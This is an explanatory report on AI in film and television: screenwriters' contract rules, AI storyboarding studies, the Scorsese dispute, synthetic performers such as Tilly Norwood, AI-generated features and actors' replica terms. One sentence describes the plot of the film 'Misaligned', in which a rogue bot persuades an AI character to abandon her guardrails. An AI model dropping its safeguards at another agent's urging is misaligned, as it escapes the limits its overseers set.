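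Under the two sets of rules, a studio that has signed the union contract has little reason to start a script with an AI draft. The draft doesn't lower the minimum fee, and any AI-written text left after the rewrite weakens the copyright. A studio might still want one to test a premise quickly, or to show a writer the kind of film it has in mind.

Article 72 does not expressly forbid a studio from filming an AI script without hiring a writer. Copyright is a stronger deterrent, as is the Academy's human-authorship rule for studios seeking a screenplay Oscar. The copyright deterrent also looks fairly stable, because the Copyright Office thinks existing law can handle AI and so isn't asking Congress for a new rule.

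### Undisclosed use

A writer must get the company's consent before using AI, but the contract provides no way to detect writers who use it without consent. Detection software won't reliably identify them either. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that it can miss nearly all the text from fine-tuned models.

A writer who hides their use of AI takes a risk, though, because Article 72 expressly treats AI-assisted writing as literary material only when the company has consented. A studio that discovered undisclosed AI passages could allege a breach of contract and try to use the lack of consent to challenge the writer's fee or credit.

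A writer who conceals AI use also creates a problem for the studio, which can't then disclose the AI-generated content as the Copyright Office expects when a work is registered. The studio might discover the omission only years later, when it sues someone for copying a scene and the other side asks how the scene was written.

Writers can also lose control of their own material, such as a confidential script, by entering it into a public AI tool. The WGA's guide warns that the terms of some of these tools allow the developer to train on whatever users type in or upload.

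Some uses of AI are hard to fit into the rules. An executive could read an AI-generated screenplay and describe its plot to Nora over lunch. Article 72 covers written material, so it's doubtful that the executive would have to disclose anything or that the studio would owe her the higher fee as a result. The WGA also worries about speech turning into writing, and tells members to refuse AI transcription of their pitch meetings because a transcript gives the company written material for free.

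### Work outside the contract

Article 72 binds only the companies that have signed the union's agreement. A microdrama producer that hasn't signed can generate a script in minutes, pay someone a small fee to clean it up, and leave that person out of the credits. Copyright law still applies, but it is a weaker deterrent for a company that sells cheap episodes quickly and doesn't expect to license the characters in ten years.

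The Writers Guild of Canada negotiated AI protections in its 2024 agreement with the country's producers. Its members had voted to authorise a strike but did not need to hold one. American writers were on strike for 148 days before they got their agreement, according to DLA Piper's *Inside the WGA and AMPTP collective bargaining agreement* (2023).

### Smaller writing staffs

Article 72 protects the pay and credit of writers who are hired, but it doesn't guarantee a number of jobs. Other parts of the contract guarantee some jobs in television. Most series must hire at least three senior writers, known as writer-producers, and more writers if enough episodes are ordered, as DLA Piper explains. From January 2027, more streaming and pay-television series will also have to keep two members of the writers' room employed during filming, in addition to the showrunner.

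Feature films have no equivalent minimum, and the television rule doesn't apply when one writer or writing team writes every episode. Some showrunners already work that way, and AI could make it practical for more of them. A showrunner who drafted all eight episodes with a model's help and the studio's consent would comply fully with Article 72, receive the credit and residuals, and wouldn't need to hire a writers' room.

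## Can AI replace the storyboard artist?

AI can now do much of the work of a live-action storyboard, which is to show the crew what the director has in mind. It is a weaker substitute in animation, where storyboard artists also work out the acting, the timing and parts of the story. Researchers have mostly tested AI tools against other software or directors, so there is little direct evidence of how the tools compare with a professional storyboard artist.

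### What a storyboard artist decides

An artist who storyboards the ferry scene starts with a page or two of dialogue. The artist chooses where the sisters stand (the staging), where the camera goes, how long each shot lasts, and what Ruth's face and hands do when she confesses. These choices affect each other. If Ruth turns her back on Joan, the audience can see her face while her sister can't.

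In live action, most of these choices are provisional, because the actors and the cinematographer will make their own during the shoot. The storyboards are mainly there so that everyone arrives expecting the same scene. Some directors draw their own storyboards.

Animation has no live shoot where actors might improve on what was planned. According to *AnimAgents* (2025), a study of AI in animation planning, teams often reorder the boards, then combine them with temporary sound into an animatic, a timed rough cut used to test the pacing before full production begins. The storyboard artist therefore does some of the work that actors, a cinematographer and an editor would do in live action.

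Two job advertisements show that storyboard artists can be hired to do more than draw. Sony Pictures Animation's *Story Artist* (2026), posted in October for a feature-film job paying about $53 to $80 an hour, asks for good drawing, "great writing skills" and a feel for character acting. The artist pitches sequences to the director and executives, invents jokes and action, and fixes problems in the story's structure. Lucasfilm's *Storyboard Artist* (2026), for a job in its animation division, puts less weight on drawing. That artist places cameras in a 3D set, edits the shots into a short movie and delivers the final camera set-ups to the next departments. Lucasfilm also lists acting out the scene for colleagues as a plus.

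An image model that draws well could do most of what a live-action director needs from a storyboard artist and still leave most of the Sony job undone.

### Making boards with an image model

The user first breaks the script into shots, or has a language model do it, and writes a prompt for each. The ferry scene might begin with a wide shot of the boat at night, then show the sisters at the rail, then Ruth's hands. If an image model gets those prompts separately, it might well draw three good pictures of different women on different ferries, because it doesn't have the earlier panels unless the user supplies them.

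To keep characters consistent, users usually attach a reference picture of each character to every prompt. In *CANVAS* (Mondal, Song and colleagues, 2026), a system built at the University of Maryland and Google scored 4.24 for character consistency with reference pictures and 2.59 without them.

Sets and props need the same care. Suppose Ruth throws the keys to the house into the sea halfway through the scene. She must have them in the panels before the throw and not in those after it, even if the film cuts away to the captain in between. To keep track of such changes, CANVAS plans the whole sequence before it draws anything, recording what each character wears in every shot, which shots share a location, and when an object moves or disappears.

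CANVAS then draws the panels in order. It stores pictures of the characters and sets as it goes, and retrieves the relevant ones for each new panel. It also draws several versions of each panel, checks them against the plan and keeps the best. When it could not reuse stored backgrounds, its score for keeping backgrounds consistent between consecutive shots fell from 4.94 to 2.12.

A written instruction such as "Low angle on Ruth, with Joan behind her" leaves open how low the camera is, how far behind Joan stands and which lens to use. In *PrevizWhiz*, the previsualisation tool from the software company Autodesk, the user builds a crude 3D set with simple figures, places a camera in it and chooses the lens. AI then turns the camera's view into a finished-looking frame. The user picks one of four settings for how closely the frame follows the rough version, and seven of the ten practitioners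 who tried the tool preferred the second-strictest. To add movement, the user can send a figure along a path and supply a video of someone making the right gesture. A clip took about a minute to generate.

Small revisions are easy. PrevizWhiz lets the user brush over part of a picture and describe what should be there instead. Changing an early decision can cause much more trouble. One animator interviewed for AnimAgents said that the new pictures then didn't match the old ones, and often everything had to be redone.

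Continuity also remains imperfect. In the PrevizWhiz study, props, lighting and costumes changed between clips even on the stricter settings, and characters who looked right in close-up often looked worse in wide shots. *Improving Character Identity Consistency in Diffusion-Based Visual Story Generation* (2026), from November, created its own test for cartoon stories because no standard one existed. Both projects used small or old models, so they probably understate what the best commercial tools can do. A coat that changes colour also matters less in a storyboard than in a finished film, and the PrevizWhiz participants said a plan doesn't usually need every object to look exactly right.

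### How good are the boards?

Fifteen people compared CANVAS storyboards side by side with those from other systems. They preferred CANVAS 68.3% of the time over the strongest alternative, a Gemini model given the previous panel and the character pictures. The result clearly favors planning ahead, but the comparison mainly tested continuity. Six identical medium shots of two women at a rail would have excellent continuity but make a dull scene. *Story2Board* (2025) tries to avoid this by also measuring how much the panels vary. But on the hardest stories in the CANVAS tests, its method scored only 3.33 for stable backgrounds, against 4.88 for CANVAS.

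Choosing the shots is a better test of whether software can replace a storyboard artist's judgement. In *SAGE*, Ran, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on short dramas. Most of the team works at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and one works at CreativeFitting, a Shanghai company that makes AI-generated dramas. Their storyboards are written lists of shots, without drawings, that guide video production.

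SAGE learned from 50 episodes with storyboards by professional directors. It compared each script with the director's storyboard and derived general rules, such as not pausing between a character's shock and the question that follows. It then wrote its own storyboards, recorded which rules it had used in each passage, and revised the rules that had made its storyboards differ from the director's. For a new script, it looks up the rules that suit each passage.

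The team tested it on 18 episodes that it had not learned from. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| | Professional directors | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | Claude Opus 4.6 with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot rhythm | 80.1 | 68.2 | 79.2 |
| Visual description | 75.1 | 67.4 | 85.1 |
| Shot scale (close-up, wide and so on) | 81.7 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| Camera angle | 76.8 | 62.1 | 74.6 |
| Camera movement | 71.6 | 53.8 | 71.2 |
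| Overall | 77.1 | 65.2 | 77.8 |

SAGE scored higher than the directors overall only because of visual description. The directors scored higher on everything else, though sometimes by very little. Ran and colleagues think SAGE did better on description because its rules require it to specify lighting, positions and framing, which people often leave implicit. But a director may leave those out because colleagues will fill them in.

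Another problem is that Claude Opus 4.6 did the scoring itself. Three professional directors checked its marks for the human storyboards, and it agreed with their consensus slightly more than they agreed with each other. But they didn't check its marks for the AI storyboards, so Claude may still favour storyboards it wrote. The lead was 0.7 points, so the result is best read as a rough tie. That is still impressive because the same model was far behind without the rules, but those rules came from people's storyboards.

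CreativeFitting then used SAGE on three dramas for 14 days. Its staff accepted 87.2% of 1,344 passages without substantive changes, and the typical time to storyboard an episode fell from more than an hour to about ten minutes. The company had helped build the system it was testing, and people working quickly may accept shots that are only adequate. But an adequate storyboard in ten minutes may be enough for a producer of low-budget serials, and the director's job becomes reviewing the shots.

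For live action, *CineVision* (2025), a study of an AI storyboard tool, comes closest to a comparison with hand drawing. Twenty-four people worked in pairs, one as director and one as cinematographer, and each pair had 50 minutes to storyboard a six-line conversation. Participants then rated how well their partner had understood their intentions. Ratings averaged 6.5 out of 7 with CineVision, 5.12 with the image generator DALL-E 3, and 4.13 with hand drawing.

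Only six of the 24 participants had more than a year's experience in the film industry, and none of those six was a storyboard artist. One participant who drew by hand said accuracy was the biggest challenge in communicating, and the pairs who drew better also communicated better. The study is decent evidence that AI helps a director who can't draw and has nobody to draw for them, but not that AI would do better than a storyboard artist.

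Some AI storyboards don't replace an artist. Independent animators often simplify or skip storyboards to save money, and one in the AnimAgents study generated them with AI because "I'm not good at storyboard". The risk to paid work is greater where a client is already paying for a team. One PrevizWhiz participant avoided relying on AI partly because clients might cut the budget if they heard that one or two people could do the job.

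### Scorsese and the Art Directors Guild

The argument over AI storyboards became a public dispute in June 2026. Jezebel's *Martin Scorsese Promotes Generative AI for Storyboarding* (2026) reports that Black Forest Labs, the German company behind the FLUX image models, announced on 2 June that Scorsese was an adviser. The company also released a video of him trying FLUX.2, which No Film School's *Martin Scorsese Embraces AI* describes as a model for generating and editing images. PetaPixel's *Director Martin Scorsese Joins AI Image Startup Black Forest Labs* (2026) says that in the video he describes a wintry town in Eastern Europe while the company's staff type the prompts.

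Scorsese mostly argues that AI helps him communicate. In a statement on Black Forest Labs' *Visual intelligence for cinema*, he says that he has made his own storyboards for 70 years and has always had trouble getting what he sees in his head across to the cast and crew. With FLUX, he says, he can show it to the production designer, art designer and cinematographer "for them to build on". He tested it on a scene and said it "allowed us to move faster without sacrificing quality or craft". He also pointed out that he had adopted new technology before, with 3D in *Hugo* and de-ageing in *The Irishman*. He doesn't appear to plan to use AI beyond preproduction.

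The Art Directors Guild, whose members include production designers, art directors, illustrators and set designers, responded the following week. In a statement printed in The Playlist's *Art Directors Guild Blasts Martin Scorsese For Embracing Job-Killing Generative AI*, the guild accused Scorsese of "turning his back on the human artists" who helped make his best-known films. It argued that visualising a director's ideas is its members' job, and that Scorsese's promotion of FLUX "circumvents" their input. It called the idea that AI could mimic or outshine them "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema". It also complained that AI companies had probably trained their models on artists' work without permission.

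Scorsese's claim about speed is plausible but poorly supported. He gave no figures, and he has a business connection to Black Forest Labs. His manager co-founded BroadLight Capital, the investment firm that introduced Scorsese to the company, according to TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support*. Still, CreativeFitting reported saving a lot of time, and the PrevizWhiz participants rated that tool faster than traditional methods. Scorsese's claim about quality is harder to check. TheWrap reported that it was unclear whether he had used AI to prepare his next film, *What Happens at Night*.

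The guild's claim about jobs is hard to apply to Scorsese himself, because if he draws his own storyboards, FLUX may have replaced his own drawing and not an illustrator's. But a detailed picture of a wintry town is closer to the work of a production designer or illustrator than to a sketch of camera positions, so the guild had reason to see it as its members' work. His endorsement also matters more than his own use of FLUX, because other directors do hire artists to draw for them and may follow his example. A critic quoted by PetaPixel said that Scorsese must understand the endorsement's potential impact.

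### Does the director gain control?

A director gains some control by showing people a particular light or colour instead of describing it. But the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. If Scorsese asks for a wintry town in Eastern Europe, that includes the rooflines, the shop signs and the width of the street. He can reject the picture and ask for another, but he is then choosing among generated pictures as much as expressing his own ideas. The PrevizWhiz participants, who had a 3D set and a camera, gave a median rating of 4 for their creative control, but only 3 for whether the results matched what they had imagined.

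An illustrator also has to fill in what the director leaves out, but a pencil sketch usually shows which parts are undecided. A photorealistic picture makes the model's guesses look as final as the director's instructions, so a production designer who receives one may not know whether the director cares about the green shutters.

The crew may not need the polish, either. One PrevizWhiz participant said rough previews were enough within a team but outsiders needed more refined ones. Another thought AI previews would do better with grant reviewers, who otherwise have to look at "3D dolls" and imagine the rest.

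Both studies raise a version of the guild's worry about input. PrevizWhiz warns that AI previews could overwrite the contributions of specialised departments, and CineVision warns that cinematographers could end up merely reproducing the director's pictures. Neither study found that this had happened. In the CineVision sessions, people using the tool collaborated more, trying out each other's suggestions and discussing why one version was better.

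Those pairs were using the tool together, though. In the promotional video, Scorsese described the idea as "to make a film in your private room", which then reaches a crew of 50 or 100. His remark supports the guild's complaint better than most of the guild's own statement does. A director who makes all the choices alone before showing the production designer a picture may leave the designer little to suggest, but if they make the picture together, the director could gain control without losing the designer's ideas.

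AI can also propose alternatives. In one SAGE test, the script had a character called Victor dominate a scene. SAGE chose a low camera that moves in on him, while the same model without the rules chose a wider shot that weakened the effect. A director could also get twenty versions of Ruth's confession from an image model in minutes.

All twenty would probably be versions of what the director asked for. A good story artist might suggest a different scene, in which the sisters are below deck and the engine cuts out just as Ruth starts to speak, or in which Joan has known about the house all along. Sony's advertisement asks for this kind of contribution. A language model can also suggest such changes if someone asks, but the experiments on AI stories found that its ideas tend to resemble one another. An animator in the AnimAgents study found most of them mediocre and spent a lot of time filtering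 them. Without an artist, the director has to do that filtering and also notice that the scene needs a different idea.

This loss is small for a live-action director who knows exactly what the shot should be and will hear other ideas on set anyway. It is much larger in animation, where a different union represents the storyboard artists.

### What the Animation Guild and DGA contracts say about AI

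Animation Guild members ratified a three-year contract with the major studios in December 2024 (Los Angeles Times, *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns*, 2024). The contract provides for written notice about AI and lets artists consult the production team about tools that don't use generative AI, according to Vitrina's *The Animation Guild Approves New AMPTP Contract*. But *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms* reports that artists can't opt out of using generative AI or stop their work from being used to train it. Screenwriters are better protected, because studios can't require them to use AI writing software.

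A studio could therefore tell its story artists to start from AI-generated panels. The artists could ask to work another way but couldn't insist on it. Three members of the guild's negotiating committee said they would vote against the deal because of its AI terms. Animation Magazine (2024) names them as Mike Rianda, who directed *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, and the writers Joey Clift and Kelly Lynne D'Angelo. The contract also included pay rises of 7%, 4% and 3.5% over its three years, and gains for storyboard artists.

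That contract expires in 2027, so the guild will soon have another chance to negotiate over AI. Sony Pictures Animation has a separate agreement that lasts until September 2028, according to The Animation Guild's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2026).

Directors negotiated more control in the contract that DGA members ratified on 25 June 2026, which runs until June 2030 (Ray, 2026, *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*). It includes terms on consultation and AI-generated footage, and renews a 2023 rule that DGA members' duties must be assigned to a person (DGA, 2023). Studios must tell the guild when they license a director's work for AI training, the Miami Herald reports, and employers will fund a programme to improve directors' AI skills (DGA, 2026).

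Television directors have a practical reason to want faster storyboards. The DGA contract guarantees them at least seven days to prepare a one-hour episode and three for a half-hour one. A director with a week to plan an episode, choose locations and meet the cast may not have time to discuss every sequence with an artist, and the production may not have hired one.

None of these terms protects an illustrator if the director personally generates the boards with AI and treats that as part of directing. The DGA's training programme could make this more common.

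## Can a screen performance be made without an actor?

A storyboard can show where Ruth stands when she confesses, but in the finished film she has to look and sound as if she means it. AI can now generate that performance without an actor, and since 2024 several features have consisted entirely of AI-generated images. Critics have mostly found the acting in them unconvincing. *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which opened in a Los Angeles cinema in December 2026, used human actors for every voice.

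### Three ways to make a performance

A production can alter an actor's on-camera performance, use a person's movement and voice to drive a computer-made character, or generate the whole performance from text and reference images.

To alter a filmed performance, the crew first shoots the scene with an actor. Software then tracks the face or body from frame to frame, changes part of it, and matches the new part to the original light and movement. ILM's *‘The Creator’* describes how, on the set of that science fiction film, effects supervisor Andrew Roberts asked the director which actors would become robots, so that Roberts could mark and measure them. The film used conventional effects, but AI tools that swap faces or adjust lips also start from existing footage.

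The actor still makes most of the acting choices. If Ruth looks at the rail, pauses and then speaks, an artist who gives her a robot's neck keeps the look and the pause. But if a director uses software after the shoot to turn Ruth's eyes towards Joan, the director has made an acting choice that the actor didn't make and might have argued against.

In performance capture, also called motion capture, the performer acts out the scene in a suit covered in markers, and cameras record how the markers move. The cameras use infrared light, so sunlight causes problems outdoors, according to Autodesk's *How motion capture (mocap) has become Hollywood’s go-to VFX character technology*. Software applies the recorded movement to a digital skeleton, and artists fit the character's body over it and correct the errors. Generative AI can shorten the process. The user supplies a video of the performer and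 a picture of the character, and the model produces a video of the character making much the same movements.

Here the acting choices belong mainly to the performer, whom the audience never sees. Jonno Davies played the singer Robbie Williams this way in *Better Man*, where Williams appears as a chimpanzee (befores & afters, 2024). Animators then have to make the performer's expressions work on a different face, which is difficult because "every audience member is an expert in facial expression", according to /Film's *Avatar*, an interview with effects supervisors.

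To generate a whole performance, film-makers design a character, make reference images, and write a prompt that describes the action, the expression and the camera. The model returns a clip lasting a few seconds. They keep or reject each clip, change the prompt and try again, then edit the best clips together and add voices.

Nobody acts in this last method. Someone other than a performer can still lead the performance, but the acting choices are split up. The prompt might specify that Ruth hesitates, while the model generates what her hands do and the director decides which version to keep. Directors also choose between takes on a normal shoot, but each of those takes contains an actor's idea about the character. With a generated clip, the model produces movement that looks likely, and the director has to notice whether it happens to mean something.

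Many productions mix the methods. An actor can record Ruth's lines while a model generates her face and body, for example.

### Tilly Norwood

The best-known synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, a photorealistic young woman whom the British production company Particle6 unveiled in 2025. Particle6's founder, Eline van der Velden, is a former actor who appeared in the film *Flying Home* and the BBC comedy *Miss Holland*, according to FEED (2026).

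Van der Velden says in TVBEurope's *Tilly is my Mickey Mouse* that designing Norwood took almost 2,000 iterations, partly because the AI engines of the time were less consistent. It is unclear how many attempts went into a finished scene, or how many people worked on each of Norwood's appearances.

CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film* says the team gradually taught Norwood to act, which makes the character sound more independent than it is. Van der Velden told TVBEurope that she creates Norwood's performances either by prompting the model or by acting the part herself with performance capture. According to TheWrap, she "played" Norwood in a March 2026 music video through motion capture, which generative AI tools had only recently begun to offer. That performance therefore had an actor, although the audience didn't see her face.

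On 6 July 2026, Particle6 announced that Norwood would star in a feature, *Misaligned*. The company describes it as a coming-of-age comedy-drama set in a digital world called the Tillyverse, according to ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026). A rogue bot persuades Tilly to abandon her guardrails, and she becomes more famous as she becomes more human. The company had already made test scenes, partly to find out whether the character could work as the lead in a story. In July the film was in early development with some collaborators attached, and its progress since then is unclear.

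Van der Velden defends Norwood as a new kind of character that doesn't replace anyone. She called AI "a new paintbrush" in Resident's *Particle6* (2025) and compared it with puppetry and computer animation, which added to what film could do without ending live acting. In FEED's *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood*, she says she controls what Norwood does and will use the character only in AI productions. She also wants actors to own digital versions of themselves that they can license. The headline of Screen Daily's *Tilly Norwood creator on "fascinating" backlash* includes her prediction that AI will triple production. That would mean more films, but not necessarily more parts for actors.

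Her account of Norwood's purpose has changed several times. She once spoke of making Norwood the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman, then told ABC News in December 2025 that this was "absolutely not my plan". In March she told TheWrap that Hollywood directors were working with Norwood and that audiences would see the character acting within a couple of months.

SAG-AFTRA condemned Tilly Norwood's creators after the character appeared. The union objected that Norwood has "no life experience to draw from, no emotion", and that audiences aren't interested in computer-generated content cut off from human experience. The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* quoted this objection again when Particle6 announced *Misaligned*. Resident reports that other critics suspect Norwood contains fragments of real actors' images and performances, taken without consent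 or pay.

The argument about life experience is weaker when van der Velden performs the part, because she can draw on her own, just as animators supply the experience that cartoon characters lack. The argument is stronger when a model generates the acting from a prompt. Her comparison with animation and puppetry is also weakest in that case, because an animator or puppeteer decides how the character moves. The argument about source material applies to both methods. The plot of *Misaligned* draws on these complaints. According to its synopsis, Tilly has no lived experience, "only access to everyone else's", and comes to feel ashamed of being built on the whole of humanity.

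### *Gods Don't Give Gifts*

The director Zack London, who works under the name Gossip Goblin, built an Instagram following of more than 1.5 million with AI-generated science fiction shorts. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* reports that AI created every image in his first feature. Fable Studios, an AI company run by Edward Saatchi, produced it. According to Takahashi's *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters* (2026), the film tells four stories about people who use strange tools to satisfy primal needs.

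People did much of the remaining work. *Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the fullest account of who they were. London wrote the film with Jacob Batchelor, Razvan Ilinca edited it, and Alexandru Mihai led the animation. The voice actors included Ben Kersley, Sam Dale and Victor Tapia. Marian Balan made sound effects by hand.

The crew prepared visual references, planned the characters' movements and recorded the voices before writing a prompt. By then, Mihai says, they already knew where the camera would go and what the character wanted. They could reject a version over a mistimed gesture or a glance in the wrong direction. If the footage they kept didn't match the recorded voice, Ilinca recut the picture or the sound.

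The singer Grimes has a small part as Zayinth Alda, an aristocrat who confronts a dealer in the slums. She recorded her lines at home in Los Angeles while London listened from Stockholm and the editor and sound engineer worked from Romania. She also helped design Alda's mechanical-looking mask and let the production use her likeness without payment. The writers reworked the role around her and dropped its British accent.

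Grimes therefore decided how Alda speaks. It's much less clear who decided how Alda walks away at the end of the argument. In a conventional animated film, an animator would have posed that movement. Here the crew may have described it precisely, or they may have liked what the model happened to produce. The making-of documentary doesn't go through the scene shot by shot, so we can't tell which.

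London and Fable don't appear to have published a budget. London told CBS News that about 31 people worked on the film and that the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). If all 31 worked those hours all year, the total would be about 97,000 hours. The true total is probably lower because some people will have worked for only part of the year, but it's still a lot of labour for a film without a camera crew. London says AI made it possible to show things that would otherwise have been "prohibitively expensive".

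The film opened on 4 December for a week in North Hollywood, with a wide release due on 22 January 2027. Some large cinema chains have agreed to show it, according to The Hollywood Reporter. Camp (2026), in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, describes the first reviews as mixed. A month earlier, Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film* (2026) complained that "moneyed interests" still believed people wanted AI-generated films. The trailer had 16 million views by then, according to Saatchi, but people who watch a free trailer out of curiosity won't necessarily buy a ticket.

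Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, sees the release as a possible test of whether audiences will accept AI-generated films. January will be a better test than one week in one cinema. Earlier, the AI-generated short *Thanksgiving Day* won a national cinema run as a festival prize but lost it before reaching the public, after a backlash against the AMC chain, according to PetaPixel's *AI Film is Pulled From Theaters Following Backlash* (2026).

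### Other AI-generated features

Film-makers have announced several AI features as the "first", with various qualifications. Hooroo Jackson's *DreadClub* describes an animated film from July 2024 that one person made, including all the performances, with AI tools. The 2026 films are therefore first only in narrower senses.

| Film | Team | Time | Reported cost | Voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DreadClub: Vampire's Verdict* (2024) | 1 person | 6 months | $405 | AI |
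| *Hell Grind* (2026) | 15 people | 14 days | Under $500,000 | AI |
| *Dreams of Violets* (2026) | Two brothers as its main creators | About 2 months | Under $2,000 | Largely the director's, altered with AI |
| *The Cully Hill Boys* (2026) | Not reported | 4 weeks | $2 million | Not reported |
| *Gods Don't Give Gifts* (2026) | About 31 people | 1 year | Not published | Human actors |

*Dreams of Violets*, shown at Tribeca in 2026, is a fictionalised account of the January 2026 protests in Tehran. Its makers, Ash and Pooya Koosha, who left Iran in 2009, describe it as the first fully AI-generated feature at a major festival. In Rotten Tomatoes' *Dreams of Violets Creators on How Their AI-Generated Film Was Made*, Ash Koosha, the director, says that filming in Iran would have risked arrest. He wrote a script and planned each sequence before using the model, which he says "becomes the camera,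 becomes the world, and becomes the performance".

Koosha could revise his film more freely than most directors who work with actors. Thirty minutes into the film, he went back and changed the locations and story in about 15 minutes of it. On a normal production, he would have had to bring the cast back. But he says that people overestimate how well a model responds to instructions, and that composition and movement still need a lot of improvement.

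The producers' press release, *Dreams of Violets to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* (Morningstar), puts the film's cost below $2,000. That figure can't include normal wages, since paying two people for two months would cost far more. For their next film, the brothers have licensed the faces and voices of ten people in return for a share of the profits.

The most detailed public figures on how many attempts a generated performance takes come from *Hell Grind*, a film produced by Higgsfield, which sells AI video tools. It screened in Cannes in May at a private industry event, not in the festival, according to The A.V. Club. For the first 25 minutes, the team generated 16,181 videos and cut them down to 253 shots, or about 64 attempts per shot. The prompts averaged 3,000 words and each produced about 15 seconds of footage, so the team generated roughly 67 hours of video in total.

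About $400,000 of the budget went on computing, according to NewKerala's *AI Film 'Hell Grind' premieres at Cannes Film Festival 2026* (2026). Higgsfield says a conventional version would have cost $50 million, but it is advertising its own product, and nobody was likely to spend that much on this film. Even at 12 hours a day, 15 people would have worked only about 2,500 hours in those two weeks, a small fraction of the labour that London describes.

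By August, Higgsfield had also made *The Cully Hill Boys*, an action comedy with a human screenwriter and licensed celebrity likenesses. Half of its $2 million budget paid for AI usage, according to Semafor's *AI startup produces fully AI-generated feature-length film* (2026).

### How good is the acting?

Most of the evidence on generated acting comes from critics who watched these few films knowing that AI had made them, and that knowledge may have made their reviews harsher. JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026) called *Hell Grind* tedious and said the eyes gave the characters away, but admitted that the film might have been convincing at first glance to someone who didn't know AI had made it. No reviewer ran anything like the blind comparisons that researchers have used for AI writing. The tools have also improved since the spring.

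Characters now keep the same face and clothes fairly well. JoBlo's critic gave *Hell Grind* credit for this, though one character briefly had a British accent. Continuity of action is worse. The A.V. Club's *We watched Tribeca's AI snuff film so you don't have to* is scathing about *Dreams of Violets* in general, and specifically complains that walls move, hands go wrong, and characters sit down or change places between shots.

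Some of these errors probably depend on how many attempts a production can afford. *Dreams of Violets* cost less than $30 per finished minute. *Hell Grind* cost about $4,200 per minute in computing alone, and *The Cully Hill Boys* about $9,000. Semafor's reviewer noted that everyone in *The Cully Hill Boys* had the right number of fingers.

More attempts won't necessarily fix expressions, because somebody has to recognise the right one. TheWrap's review of *Dreams of Violets* describes long close-ups of eyelashes and tears, but facial expressions that seem generic. The models could evidently draw a tear in detail, but the critic didn't find the person crying believable. The problem would be worse in Ruth's confession, because she has to feel guilty while trying to hide it. Where she looks also matters a great deal, which may be why London's crew rejected shots over a single glance.

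Interplay between characters has been another weakness. In *The Cully Hill Boys*, Semafor reports, a character reacts far too calmly to a violent beating. The reviewer calls poor prompting the equivalent of bad acting, but it may be closer to bad directing, since somebody presumably watched the calm reaction and kept it. On a set, the actors would have helped the director by responding to each other. One hears how the other delivers a line and reacts to it, and the other can then change the next line. When a performance is prompted, the film-makers have to think of every reaction themselves or hope that the model produces a good one.

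Long takes are difficult simply because generated clips are short. The *Hell Grind* team worked with clips of about 15 seconds, and its finished shots averaged about six seconds. If the director wanted Ruth's two-minute confession in one unbroken take, the crew would need to join at least eight clips invisibly, and her mood would have to develop across all of them. Many films cut every few seconds anyway, so this limit matters much less in a chase. But quick cuts don't always work, and TheWrap's critic found those in *Dreams of Violets* distracting.

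Critics who disliked the films have sometimes still found some merit in them. *The AI Movie 'Hell Grind' Made Me Feel Something Real* (2026) describes a moment of real feeling, even though one character doesn't seem to know how to hold a slice of pizza. The critic doesn't expect AI actors to play a big role in dramas like *Tár*. In *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks*, Barlow (2026) concluded that Hollywood could stop worrying for now.

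Genre probably makes a large difference. Alda wears a mask and the guard who follows her out has no face, so the audience hears a human performance but sees little human expression to compare it with. Science fiction and fantasy offer many characters like that, but in a scene of two sisters talking on a ferry, the audience would see their faces.

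## What do actors' contracts require for digital replicas and synthetic performers?

Grimes let the makers of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* use her likeness without payment, but a studio under SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract usually has to get an actor's signed consent and pay for a performance it creates from their likeness. If the studio uses a synthetic performer, it has to negotiate with the union.

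SAG-AFTRA won most of these terms after its 2023 strike, and its *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) contains the original wording. A new contract amends them from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. Members approved it on 4 June with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026).

### Three kinds of artificial performance

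An "employment-based" replica copies the voice or likeness of an actor the studio hired for the film, and shows the actor doing something they never performed. For example, the studio might scan the actor playing Ruth and use the scan to add a scene at the harbour.

An "independently created" replica also shows a recognisable actor playing a character, but the studio hasn't hired that actor for the role. The studio might build the replica from old footage or license one the actor already owns.

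The contract calls a synthetic performer a "Synthetic" only if the studio has hired no one for the role and no human provides the voice. The table shows the main terms for each category.

| | Whose agreement the studio needs | Minimum pay | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment-based replica, same film | The actor's, with exceptions | The actor's daily rate for each day of work replaced, with exceptions | Yes, if the actor would have earned them in person |
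| Employment-based replica, another film | The actor's, separately | Day rate, with an exception for some highly paid actors | Yes, where they apply |
| Independently created replica | The actor's, with free-speech exceptions | Day rate (new in 2026) | Yes, if the actor would have earned them in person (new in 2026) |
| Synthetic | No actor's, but the studio must notify the union and bargain | None fixed | None fixed |

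SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) lists a separate replica category for background actors. The replica rules don't cover performance capture. For example, an actor who plays a chimpanzee in a marker suit earns a wage for acting, under special conditions in the 2023 contract. Voice actors in television animation also have separate contracts, which members renewed in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

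### What the actor has to agree to

A studio that wants an actor's help in making a digital replica must tell the actor at least 48 hours ahead, or at the time of hiring if that is less than 48 hours ahead. The actor must sign or initial a separate clause in the employment contract, or sign a separate document.

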